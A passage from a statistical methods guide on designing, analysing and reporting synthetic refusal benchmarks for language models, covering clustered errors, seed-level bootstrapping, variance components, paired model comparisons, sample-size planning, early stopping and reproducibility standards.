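Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has only a few. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. Translations of a question resemble variants of a seed, so the MGSM result is probably the most relevant here. However, results from three tests of ability are not enough to predict the ratio for refusals.

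### A bootstrap that resamples seeds

The bootstrap estimates the same error by simulation. The evaluator draws 50 seeds at random from the 50 in the benchmark, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw adds all 20 of that seed's verdicts to the sample, and the average of the sample is one simulated refusal rate. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the simulated rates is the estimated standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a 95% interval.

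The estimated error depends on what the evaluator resamples. In the worked case, resampling seeds gives about 4.6 points, resampling the 200 prompts gives 2.8, and resampling individual responses gives 1.4. Resampling the variants again within each drawn seed would give about 4.9, because the seed averages already include variant error and this counts that error twice.

With few seeds, both clustering and the bootstrap tend to understate the error. On Qiu's mathematics problems, a nominal 95% interval from resampling templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found that clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage when data were scarce. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that averages of many independent observations are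 approximately normal.)

In that simulation, only a Bayesian model with a separate success probability for each group reached the intended coverage at every sample size. This model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same distributions that it assumed. But when Bowyer and colleagues checked other assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ordinary ones.

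For a moderate number of seeds, a simple partial remedy is to replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with the value from a *t* distribution with *S* − 1 degrees of freedom. This value is 2.01 for 50 seeds and 2.26 for ten.

### Separating variants from repeat noise

An evaluator needs the separate variances to find out how much wording matters or to plan a later benchmark. Refusal shares differ among a seed's variants because of repeat noise as well as wording, so the evaluator has to calculate the variance between repeats first.

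1. For each prompt, take the share of refusals *p̂* and calculate *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *R*/(*R* − 1). The average over all prompts estimates the repeat variance.
2. For each seed, calculate the sample variance of its prompts' refusal shares, dividing by *V* − 1. The average over seeds estimates σ²_variant + σ²_repeat/*R*. Subtract the repeat variance divided by *R* to get the variant variance.
3. Calculate the sample variance of the seed averages, dividing by *S* − 1. Subtract the average from step 2, before its correction, divided by *V*. What remains is the seed variance.

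In the worked example, step 1 gives about 0.07. Step 2 gives 0.064 before the correction and 0.064 − 0.014 = 0.05 after it. Step 3 gives 0.106 − 0.016 = 0.09. Without the correction, the estimate of the variant variance would be 28% too high. With only one response per prompt, the estimate would be 0.12, more than double the true value, and step 1 would be impossible because it divides by *R* − 1, which would be zero.

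The lock and wasps' nest seeds, each with five variants and five responses per variant, show how the correction works. The lock variants produced 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 refusals. The variance of their refusal shares is 0.02, and the variance expected from repeat noise alone is 0.056, so the estimate for wording is −0.036. The wasps' nest variants produced 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0 refusals. Their variance is 0.30 with no repeat noise, so the estimate for wording is also 0.30. The negative estimate should stay in the average, which is 0.132 for the two seeds, even though a true variance can't be negative. Replacing it with zero would raise the average to 0.15, and doing this for many seeds would make wording appear to matter even if it had no effect.

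With several runs, a similar subtraction estimates the variance between runs. If the run averages have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and variants and repeats alone would produce 1.8, the shift between runs has a standard deviation of about √(2.7² − 1.8²) = 2 points. This estimate may include some of the seed-by-run variation, and it is very rough with only a few runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang tested how well five answers per question could estimate the data noise in the difference between two models on the MATH500 benchmark, treating 1,000 real answers per question as the truth. Without the correction for repeat noise, the estimates were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding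 more questions couldn't help because every question contributed the same bias.

According to the same paper, when evaluators run a whole benchmark five times, the standard deviation of the five scores measures only prediction noise, because the questions never change. In the worked case, that standard deviation would be about 1.9 points, and the standard error of the average score would be 0.8, the figure for new responses alone. Calculating the repeat variance prompt by prompt from the same responses gives a steadier estimate of that error.

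### Whether repeats matter as much for refusals

Repeats can help more when the repeat variance is a larger share of the total variance. Miller works through a case in which the probability of a correct answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Using two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and using four reduces it by half. Unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds, because the differences between questions remain.

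Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, because every probability becomes 0 or 1. Wang also found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

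Wang also proposes a simple model of how the probabilities vary between questions, a Beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*. Under this model, repeat variance makes up half of the variance of a single verdict. The model fits the study's benchmarks well, but they all measure correctness, and Wang notes that the findings may not carry over to other evaluations.

Larsen's flip rates allow a rough check of the Beta model. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time, and at that rate the Beta model predicts that about 35% of prompts would get mixed verdicts in five responses. Larsen measured only 12.6% at temperature 1, even though Larsen's three labels allow more flips than the Beta model's two. For Qwen3 8B, which refused 92.5% of the time, the prediction is 14% and the measured rate was 18.4%. An evaluator should therefore estimate the repeat variance from the benchmark's own responses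 rather than assume it is half the total.

### Paired differences between two models

Suppose 30% of model X's responses in the worked case are refusals, with a standard error of 4.6 points for new seeds, and 22% of model Y's responses to the same prompts are, with a standard error of 4.1 points. If the two measurements were independent, the difference of 8 points would have a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.1²) = 6.2 points. The 95% interval would run from −4 to 20 points, so the data wouldn't show which model refuses more.

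The measurements aren't independent, because a seed that sounds criminal tends to raise both refusal rates. As with shared generation runs, much of that effect cancels out of the difference. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' seed averages, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2*r* × SE_X × SE_Y).

With a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. The interval now runs from about 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero, so the same data show that model X refuses more.

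The evaluator can avoid working out the correlation by subtracting Y's average from X's for each seed, then calculating the clustered standard error of the 50 differences. A bootstrap also works if it draws the same seeds for both models each time. The random draws for X and Y are unrelated, so there is no reason to match X's third response to a prompt with Y's third. As Wang points out, averaging over the repeats uses the data better.

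Pairing is standard advice, and Miller recommends it wherever two models answer the same questions, but the paper's numerical example understates the benefit. For two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, the paper reports that pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. The paper's formula actually gives 1/12, a reduction of half rather than a third. The advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions also relies on the 1/9 figure. With the corrected value, the calculation gives about 730 questions instead of 969.

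Wang compared every pair of models on many benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of a difference was about 6 points without pairing, about 4 with either pairing or averaging over repeated answers alone, and between 1 and 2 with both. The two methods work well together because pairing removes much of the variation between questions, and averaging reduces the prediction noise that makes up most of the rest. Two refusal policies may agree less about individual prompts than two models do about which programming problems are hard, in which case pairing would help less.

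The design effect for a single model's refusal rate doesn't apply to a paired difference between models. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its own data, in which all four models answered every prompt. Shared prompts make the comparison more precise, so widening its confidence interval by the single-model design effect would adjust it in the wrong direction.

The differences can still be correlated within groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the intraclass correlation of paired differences within the 14 subjects of a large knowledge test, for nine pairs of closely ranked models. The median was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, this gives a design effect of 1.9. For the most extreme pair, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect about 32. The differences in the refusal benchmark should therefore be clustered by seed, because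 model X may be especially likely to refuse any prompt about locks.

The sign test, a popular shortcut, ignores this clustering. Suppose X and Y each respond once to 200 prompts, and X alone refuses 26 while Y alone refuses ten. The test disregards the prompts on which the models agree and calculates (26 − 10)/√(26 + 10) = 2.7, where anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Wang shows that bootstrapping individual questions gives nearly the same answer. But if most of the 26 prompts are variants of a few lock-related seeds, the evidence that the models differ is much weaker than a value of 2.7 would normally mean.

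### Refusal rates near 0 or 100%

Modern models refuse few plainly harmless requests and answer few plainly dangerous ones, so many refusal rates lie close to 0 or 100%. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails there because it can extend below 0 or above 100% and has zero width when all the verdicts are the same.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true rate by simulating 80,000 sets of results with between three and 100 questions. They drew the true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap also missed the true rate too often.

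Two alternatives worked well in the simulations. One is the Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform distribution over all possible rates. The other is the Wilson interval, whose limits are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²))/(1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

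All three require independent observations, so an evaluator with several responses per seed has to adjust *n*. Suppose a harmless benchmark has 50 seeds with 20 responses each, and the model refuses ten times, always on the same seed. The refusal rate is 1% and the clustered standard error is also 1 point, so the usual interval runs from −1% to 3%. A Wilson interval with *n* = 1,000 runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, which is far too narrow because all ten refusals came from one seed.

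If the 1,000 responses were independent, the standard error of the 1% refusal rate would be 0.31 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 3.2 times as large, so the design effect is about 10 and the effective sample size is 99. With a sample size of 99, the Wilson formula gives an interval from 0.2% to 5.5%. This interval is approximate because the design effect depends on one unusual seed, but it accounts for how few requests produced a refusal.

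If the model never refuses, the evaluator can't estimate the design effect from the data, but can still calculate the upper 95% limit on the refusal rate for two extreme cases. If the 1,000 responses were independent, the limit would be 0.3%. If all 20 responses to each seed got the same verdict, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the limit would be 5.8%. A design effect of 10.1, taken from a similar benchmark on which the model sometimes refused, would give a limit of 3.0%. When a model refuses every dangerous request, the same limits apply to the rate at which it answers them.

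The Bayesian model for grouped data that Bowyer and colleagues recommend can also be used when there are no refusals. It treats each seed's refusal probability as a draw from a Beta distribution and estimates how much the seeds differ. In that case, however, the estimated difference depends largely on the prior, so the evaluator should check whether another reasonable prior changes the interval.

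Independence matters just as much when a perfect score serves as evidence that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no harmful responses favours one harm rate over another. With 520 independent prompts, it favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. If the 520 prompts were ten variants each of 52 seeds, and all variants of a seed always got the same verdict, the factor of 14 would fall to 1.3.

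## Choosing the numbers of seeds, variants and repeats

With a budget of 1,000 responses, an evaluator could send 1,000 different requests once each, or a single prompt 1,000 times. The best way to divide the budget depends on the claim, so the evaluator should first write down the claim and the error it can tolerate. In the worked case with a 30% refusal rate, one response per prompt gives a standard error of 1.9 points, which is enough to claim that "the model refuses 30% of these 200 prompts, give or take 5 points". Claiming that "the model refuses 30% of harmless requests that sound criminal, give or take 5 points" requires a standard error of about 2.5 points when generalizing to new seeds. Fifty seeds are too few to achieve that, however many responses the evaluator collects for each.

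### Running a pilot

To predict the error of a planned benchmark, the evaluator needs rough values for the variances between seeds, between variants and between repeats. A pilot can estimate them if it has at least two variants per seed and two repeats per variant, because variance can't be estimated from a single observation.

Two of each is a bare minimum. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) studied systems that search for documents and then answer questions from them. With two search attempts per question, differences between questions seemed to account for 69.5% of the variance and differences between attempts for 16.5%. With five attempts at the same 48 questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%.

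For the worked case, 20 seeds with four variants and two repeats would be a reasonable pilot of 160 responses. If refusal shares were normally distributed, which is only roughly true, this pilot would estimate the variance between variants (0.05) with a standard error just under 0.02. Using two variants would halve the number of responses but raise the standard error to about 0.03. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources (equivalent to seeds). Pilots with only six sources were used to predict how much the spread would grow if the same number of problems came from fewer templates, and those predictions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

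Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for the evaluation itself, so it's worth running only if later evaluations reuse its estimates. Results from earlier models on the same frozen benchmark can serve as a pilot without new model calls. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Qiu found that results from three earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten. Individual systems varied a lot, though, and a developer can change a model's refusal policy completely between versions.

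One faulty variant can badly distort the variance estimates. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing found that the wording of the instructions accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. That figure excludes a version of the instructions that didn't ask for a letter and produced many truncated responses. Including that version and scoring its truncated responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

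### Four ways to spend 1,000 responses

The variances in the worked case are 0.09 between seeds, 0.05 between variants and 0.07 between repeats. The table shows the standard errors for four designs, which exclude any shift between generation runs.

| Seeds × variants × repeats | Error for new seeds | Error for new variants of the same seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 × 20 | 5.4 points | 3.3 points |
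| 50 × 4 × 5 | 4.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 × 20 × 1 | 4.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 200 × 5 × 1 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |

Replacing 20 repeats with 20 variants cuts the error for the same 50 seeds by two thirds. It reduces the error for requests in general only a little, because the choice of 50 seeds alone contributes 4.2 points. Using 100 seeds with one variant and one response each would give an error of 4.6 points for requests in general, the same as the 50 × 4 × 5 design, with a tenth of the responses. If the claim is only about the frozen prompts, all four designs have the same error, 0.8 points.

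The evaluator can also reduce the effect of a shift between generation runs, without collecting more responses, by taking one variant of each seed from each of four runs instead of all four from one run. With the 2-point shift assumed earlier, this lowers the error for new runs on the same 50 seeds from 2.7 points to 2.0.

### Published comparisons

Studies of other kinds of evaluation mostly agree that adding new sources helps more than repeating existing ones. In Qiu's test with 100 mathematics problems, using 50 templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 points to 3.9. With 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Using fewer sources mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two code repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random. Variants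 of a padlock request are probably more like problems from one template than like tasks from one repository.

Ning and colleagues compared three designs that each used about 34 million tokens.

| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per attempt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The design with the most questions was the most precise. But when Ning and colleagues counted fees, including discounts for cached text, they couldn't tell whether more questions or more answers per question gave better value. Caching should matter less for a refusal benchmark of short prompts, which have little text to reuse.

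On MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation planned from a pilot, which used every available question before adding new wordings of the instructions. For the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

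None of these studies measured refusal rates, so they support the preference for breadth but not any particular number of seeds.

### How many repeats when variants cost money

If new prompts are free and only the number of responses is limited, one response per prompt gives the lowest variance. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a related measurement. In practice, each variant has a cost *c_v* to write, filter and check, and each response has a cost *c_r*, which includes its verdict.

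For a fixed list of seeds, *N* variants with *R* repeats each cost *N*(*c_v* + *Rc_r*), and the variance from wording and repeats is (σ²_variant + σ²_repeat/*R*)/*N*. With a budget *B*, the evaluator can afford *N* = *B*/(*c_v* + *Rc_r*) variants, so the variance is

(σ²_variant + σ²_repeat/*R*)(*c_v* + *Rc_r*)/*B*.

When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on *R*. One is proportional to σ²_variant*c_r* × *R* and grows with more repeats, while the other is proportional to σ²_repeat*c_v*/*R* and shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

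*R* = √((*c_v*/*c_r*)(σ²_repeat/σ²_variant)).

If a checked variant costs ten times as much as a response, the worked case gives *R* = √(10 × 0.07/0.05) = 3.7, or about four repeats. With three or five repeats, the variance is within 2% of the minimum, but it is 40% above the minimum with one repeat and 21% above it with ten. Even if the pilot's estimate of the variance between variants were half or double the true value, the formula would still give three to five repeats.

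Ning and colleagues used a formula of the same form to estimate how much precision they lost by taking only one answer per search attempt. Across 15 combinations of settings, the estimated penalty ranged from 0% to 9.9% of the variance, although the largest estimate was very uncertain.

The best number of repeats is lower when several models share the prompts, because the evaluator pays for each variant once but for responses from every model. With ten models, the cost ratio per model falls from 10 to 1, and *R* falls to 1.2.

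The same reasoning gives the best number of variants per seed for a claim about new seeds. If each new seed costs *c_s* to find and describe, that number is √((*c_s*/*c_v*)(σ²_variant/σ²_seed)). In the worked case, if a seed costs as much as ten variants, the formula gives about 2.4, so two or three variants per seed are enough.

### When many repeats are right

The formula gives a high number of repeats when prompts are expensive. If a biologist has to check every variant, and each check costs as much as 200 responses, *R* is about 17. Repeats are also the only way to reduce the error when the claim concerns a small, fixed set of scenarios. With the repeat variance of the worked case, 12 fixed prompts need about 15 repeats each to bring the error of their average down to 2 points.

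Repeats also help find prompts that fail only rarely. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Without a safety prompt, 5.9% of responses were failures by StrongREJECT's own scoring with five responses per prompt, and 6.0% with 25. But the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 34 to 50, so a list of vulnerable prompts made after five responses would have missed 16 of them.

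Concentrating repeats on the prompts that look unstable does not always save money. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes sampling every question a few times, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to the observed standard deviations. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that this approach can be less efficient than an even split when the initial sample is small.

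Repeating only the prompts whose first verdicts disagree can bias the measured refusal rate. Suppose the evaluator samples every prompt twice and adds eight more responses only if the two verdicts differ. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.95 gets two matching verdicts, and so no further responses, about 90% of the time. Its recorded refusal rate would average about 98%. If the model nearly always refuses most prompts in the benchmark because they are harmful, these errors are mostly upward and don't cancel. Sampling every prompt the same number of times avoids this bias. If the evaluator does follow up selected prompts, their refusal rates should come only from the new responses.

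### Planning for a 5-point difference

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between models X and Y, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Both models answer the same prompts. Miller gives a formula for the required number of independent questions, which also works with seeds:

*S* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D*/0.05².

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. *D* is the variance, from seed to seed, of the difference between the two models' average refusal rates:

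*D* = σ²_seed difference + σ²_variant difference/*V* + (σ²_repeat,X + σ²_repeat,Y)/(*VR*).

The calculation assumes values of 0.032 for the seed difference, 0.04 for the variant difference, and 0.07 and 0.06 for the repeats. These values reproduce the 3.1-point error of the earlier paired comparison on 50 seeds. The calculation also assumes that the seeds are independent draws, that the judge is equally accurate for both models, and that a generation run affects both models alike. The numbers of seeds are rounded up to the next multiple of five.

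| Variants × repeats | *D* | Seeds needed | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.202 | 635 | 635 |
| 2 × 1 | 0.117 | 370 | 740 |
| 4 × 1 | 0.075 | 235 | 940 |
| 4 × 5 | 0.049 | 155 | 3,100 |

Designs with fewer seeds therefore need more responses, and which row of the table to use depends on how hard it is to find new seeds. With only 50 seeds, the smallest difference that the 4 × 5 design has an 80% chance of detecting is 8.7 points. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take four times as many seeds as the table shows.

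Wang makes the best case for using repeats to compare models. When two similar models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling their answers is often larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the sampling noise was about six times as large. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the standard error to 24% of its original value. Asking 36 times as many questions once each would reduce it to 17%, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 questions. A generator can keep producing prompts, so repeats have less of an advantage on a synthetic benchmark unless independent seeds run out.

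### Deciding in advance when to stop

Suppose X and Y have the same refusal rate, and the evaluator tests for a difference after each batch of prompts, stopping once it is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false positive is 14% with five equal batches and 19% with ten. Adding repeats to the same prompts is no safer. If the error estimate includes only the variation between responses to the same prompt, enough repeats will make even a tiny difference between the models on those prompts significant, and that difference may disappear with new seeds.

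The simplest protection is to fix the number of seeds in advance and test once. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential tests, which medical researchers use to end trials early. The evaluator decides in advance how many times to test the data, and each test uses a stricter threshold than a single test would. For five tests, the Pocock method used in the paper raises the critical z-value from 1.96 to 2.41.

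In the design with two variants and one repeat, this raises the maximum from about 370 seeds to 450, in five batches of 90. The test can end after the first batch if the observed difference is at least 8.7 points. A difference that ends the test that early will tend to be an overestimate, because a true difference of 5 points could produce an observed difference that large only by chance. The method assumes independent observations, so each batch should consist of new seeds in random order, with all their variants.

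Another rule is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever the refusal rate. Arviv and colleagues applied such a rule to a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models and saved 80% of the cost by accepting an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points. But an ordinary confidence interval's coverage is guaranteed only when the sample size is chosen in advance. For evaluators who want to check after every response, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops.

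*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes *optstop*, a UK AI Security Institute tool that stops sampling individual prompts or whole groups once their intervals are narrow enough. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten repeats each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the responses, and the largest change in a score was 2.2 points. These tests compared shortened runs with full runs on the same items, so they don't show how well the scores would hold for new seeds.

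The tool samples more cautiously when the measured rate is below 1%, but not when it is above 99%. This safeguard therefore covers a model that refuses nearly every dangerous request only if the evaluator codes compliance, rather than refusal, as 1. Pilditch validated the safeguard separately, because the lowest score in the nine tests was about 5%.

### Starting designs

The designs below are recommendations calculated from the invented variances, not established standards. A pilot should replace those variances with measured ones.

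| Purpose | Seeds × variants × repeats | Responses per model | Reasons for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 100 × 1 × 1 | 100 | Every response covers a new request. The error for new seeds is 4.6 points, enough to tell a 10% refusal rate from a 30% one. |
| Model comparison | 370 × 2 × 1 | 740 | 370 seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Without a second variant it would take 635 seeds. More repeats would cost more than they save unless seeds are scarce. |
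| Per-prompt audit | 50 × 1 × 20 | 1,000 | The 50 stands for however many prompts need auditing. One variant is enough because the claim is about exact wordings. Twenty repeats keep each prompt's standard error to 11 points or less. Showing that a model answers a prompt less than 1% of the time takes about 300. |
| Published benchmark | 200 × 4 × 2 | 1,600 | 200 seeds bring the error for new seeds to 2.6 points, including a 2-point shift between runs. One variant per seed comes from each of four generation runs, which halves the error from that shift. Two repeats are the minimum for estimating the repeat variance. |

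## Reporting the result so that others can reproduce it

If one evaluator reports that a model refuses 30% of harmless requests and another reports 36%, a reader can't tell from the two figures why they differ. The evaluators may have used different prompts, settings or rules for partial answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because two evaluators ran the test with different software.

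### Three kinds of reproduction

A reader may want to verify the calculations, retest the model on the same prompts, or check whether a new benchmark from the same seeds gives a similar rate. The evaluator has to publish different things for each.

| Purpose | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Every verdict, with identifiers for its seed, generation run, variant and repeat; the analysis code |
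| Resample the responses | The exact prompts and system prompt; the model version, provider and dates; the temperature and other settings; the judge's model, instructions and settings |
| Regenerate the benchmark | The seeds; the generator's model version, instructions and settings; the seed configuration and code; the filters and the record of rejected candidates |

The identifiers matter as much as the verdicts. Given a list of 300 refusals and 700 other verdicts without identifiers, a reader can calculate the error only by treating all responses as independent. With identifiers, the reader can cluster by seed or fit a model that divides the variance among its sources, as Keller and colleagues did for 22 language models in their report for NIST.

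Saved responses can reveal faults that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and compared the results with the official records item by item. On one test, the official responses from the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero, but the new ones contained text. The same fault could easily go unnoticed in a refusal benchmark if the judge labelled empty responses as refusals.

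A reader who resamples the responses should expect a similar refusal rate, but not identical verdicts. In the worked case (50 seeds, four variants, five repeats), two measurements on the same 200 prompts should differ by more than 2.3 points only about 5% of the time. A larger gap suggests that the model, a setting or the judge has changed. If the provider has withdrawn the model, readers can check the result only against the saved responses.

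Others need the prompts themselves to reproduce a result, because the same recipe can produce different prompts. On another HELM test, Batzner and colleagues couldn't compare the two sets of results because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same recipe selected different examples. That test drew on an existing dataset, whereas a generator that samples at temperature 1 will write different prompts even if the software stays the same.

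### What Bloom and SomaliBench make reproducible

Gupta and colleagues tell users to cite Bloom results together with the seed configuration, and they publish the configurations for their own experiments. Others can use a configuration to generate a new suite, as long as the provider still offers the generator model, but they can't use it to test another model on the original scenarios.

Meridian Labs has the same citation rule for Petri Bloom. In its example, the user specifies on the command line which models write the scenarios, conduct the conversation, answer and judge. Publishing only the directory that defines the behaviour would leave out those names, so evaluators should also publish the commands or the logs.

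*SomaliBench Eval* tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, each in English and Somali. Its reproducibility checklist includes a configuration file, nine scripts, the versions of the software that ran the models and a single master random seed. The prompts are public, and the paper prints the judge's instructions in full. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore repeat the test.

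However, the responses and individual verdicts stay on the author's computer. According to the checklist, rerunning the analysis reproduces the published tables byte for byte, but outsiders can't confirm this without the verdicts. They can check some results using the published counts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 93 requests only in English and none only in Somali, which is enough to recalculate the 93-point gap and its interval. But they can't use the counts to check whether the judge labelled a particular response correctly.

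The study also collected one response per prompt at temperature 0, so it does not estimate refusal probabilities. It did not log why each response ended, and it reports that an unknown number may have hit the 512-token limit.

### The minimum statistical report

A report on a synthetic refusal benchmark needs at least:

- the numbers of generation runs, seeds, variants per seed and repeats per variant
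- the rule for counting refusals, and the rate if partial answers count the other way
- the numbers of blocked, empty and missing responses, and how the evaluator treated them
- the standard error, with a statement of what could vary and what stayed fixed
- the refusal rate in each generation run
- the number of prompts that the model refused in none, some or all of their repeats.

Missing verdicts can change the refusal rate by more than its standard error. Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses have no verdict and 300 of the other 960 are refusals. Leaving out the 40 gives a refusal rate of 31.3%, but the rate for all 1,000 could be from 30% to 34%. The standard error for resampling the frozen prompts is only 0.8 points.

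The last item on the list shows whether a 30% refusal rate comes from a few prompts that the model always refuses or from many that it sometimes refuses. It also lets readers compare flip rates between studies with different numbers of repeats.

### Why "mean ± standard deviation over three runs" is ambiguous

If a paper reports a refusal rate of "30% ± 3 over three runs", "run" could mean judging the saved responses again, sending the same prompts again, or generating a new benchmark. In the worked case with one response per prompt and a 2-point shift between generation runs, the standard deviation over many runs would be about 1.9 points if the evaluator resent the same prompts, 3.2 if they reran the generator on the same seeds, and 5.3 if they also drew new seeds. With only three runs, an observed standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with all of these values, so the reader can't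 tell what the evaluator repeated.

The "± 3" is ambiguous too, because some papers use the same symbol for the standard error or the half-width of the interval. If it is the standard deviation of the three results, the standard error of their mean is 3/√3, or 1.7 points. The 95% interval is then plus or minus 7.5 points, because a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom has a multiplier of 4.30.

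Even guidance on good reporting can leave unclear what a reported spread measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and includes invented passages as models of good practice. One passage gives a mean score of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2%, but doesn't specify what the deviation is taken over. Another gives the same mean with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten full runs of the benchmark. A third gives the same mean and interval but reports five runs. With ten runs, 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is 5.1, which is close to half the interval's width. The interval therefore seems to come from the spread between runs on the same 48 questions, in which case it would leave out the error from the choice of questions.

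The problem is common. According to Future Ethics's summary of the NIST report by Keller and colleagues, evaluators who report confidence intervals often calculate them with methods that don't fit the quantity they are estimating.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence such as "We generated three benchmarks from the same 50 seeds, tested the model once on each, and report the standard deviation of the three refusal rates."

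### Existing standards

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide released in January 2026 for comment until 31 March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and still linked to its initial draft in July. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

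STREAM is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with their models. *Every Eval Ever* is a file format and public repository for evaluation results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines records from that repository with descriptions of benchmarks and flags missing information. None of these standards is binding.

| Standard | What it asks for | Gap for a synthetic refusal benchmark |
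|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft and the Network's guide | Practices for choosing benchmarks and running them; the NIST draft also covers analysis and reporting | The Network's guide excludes refusal tests and the building of new evaluations |
| STREAM, version 1 | At minimum: number of items, scoring method, model version, active safeguards and a measure of uncertainty. For full credit: also sampling settings and number of runs | No item for the generator, its filters, or the numbers of seeds and variants |
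| *Every Eval Ever* | Few required fields; optional ones for temperature, number of samples, standard errors and individual responses | No section on how the prompts came about |
| *Evaluation Cards* | No compulsory fields; a warning if the temperature or token limit is missing | The reproducibility check ignores random seeds and hardware; the comparison of scores ignores sampling error |

The Network's guide also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but some of its advice still applies to refusal tests. For example, it recommends that evaluators who refine a protocol in stages record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

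STREAM treats refusals mainly as an obstacle to measuring capability. If refusals affect the test, the report should say by how much, for example by giving the number of items the model refused. The standard also requires a measure of uncertainty but mostly lets the evaluator choose which one. In the worked case, either the 0.8-point error for the frozen prompts or the 4.6-point error for new seeds would meet the minimum, even if the report didn't explain what that error covers.

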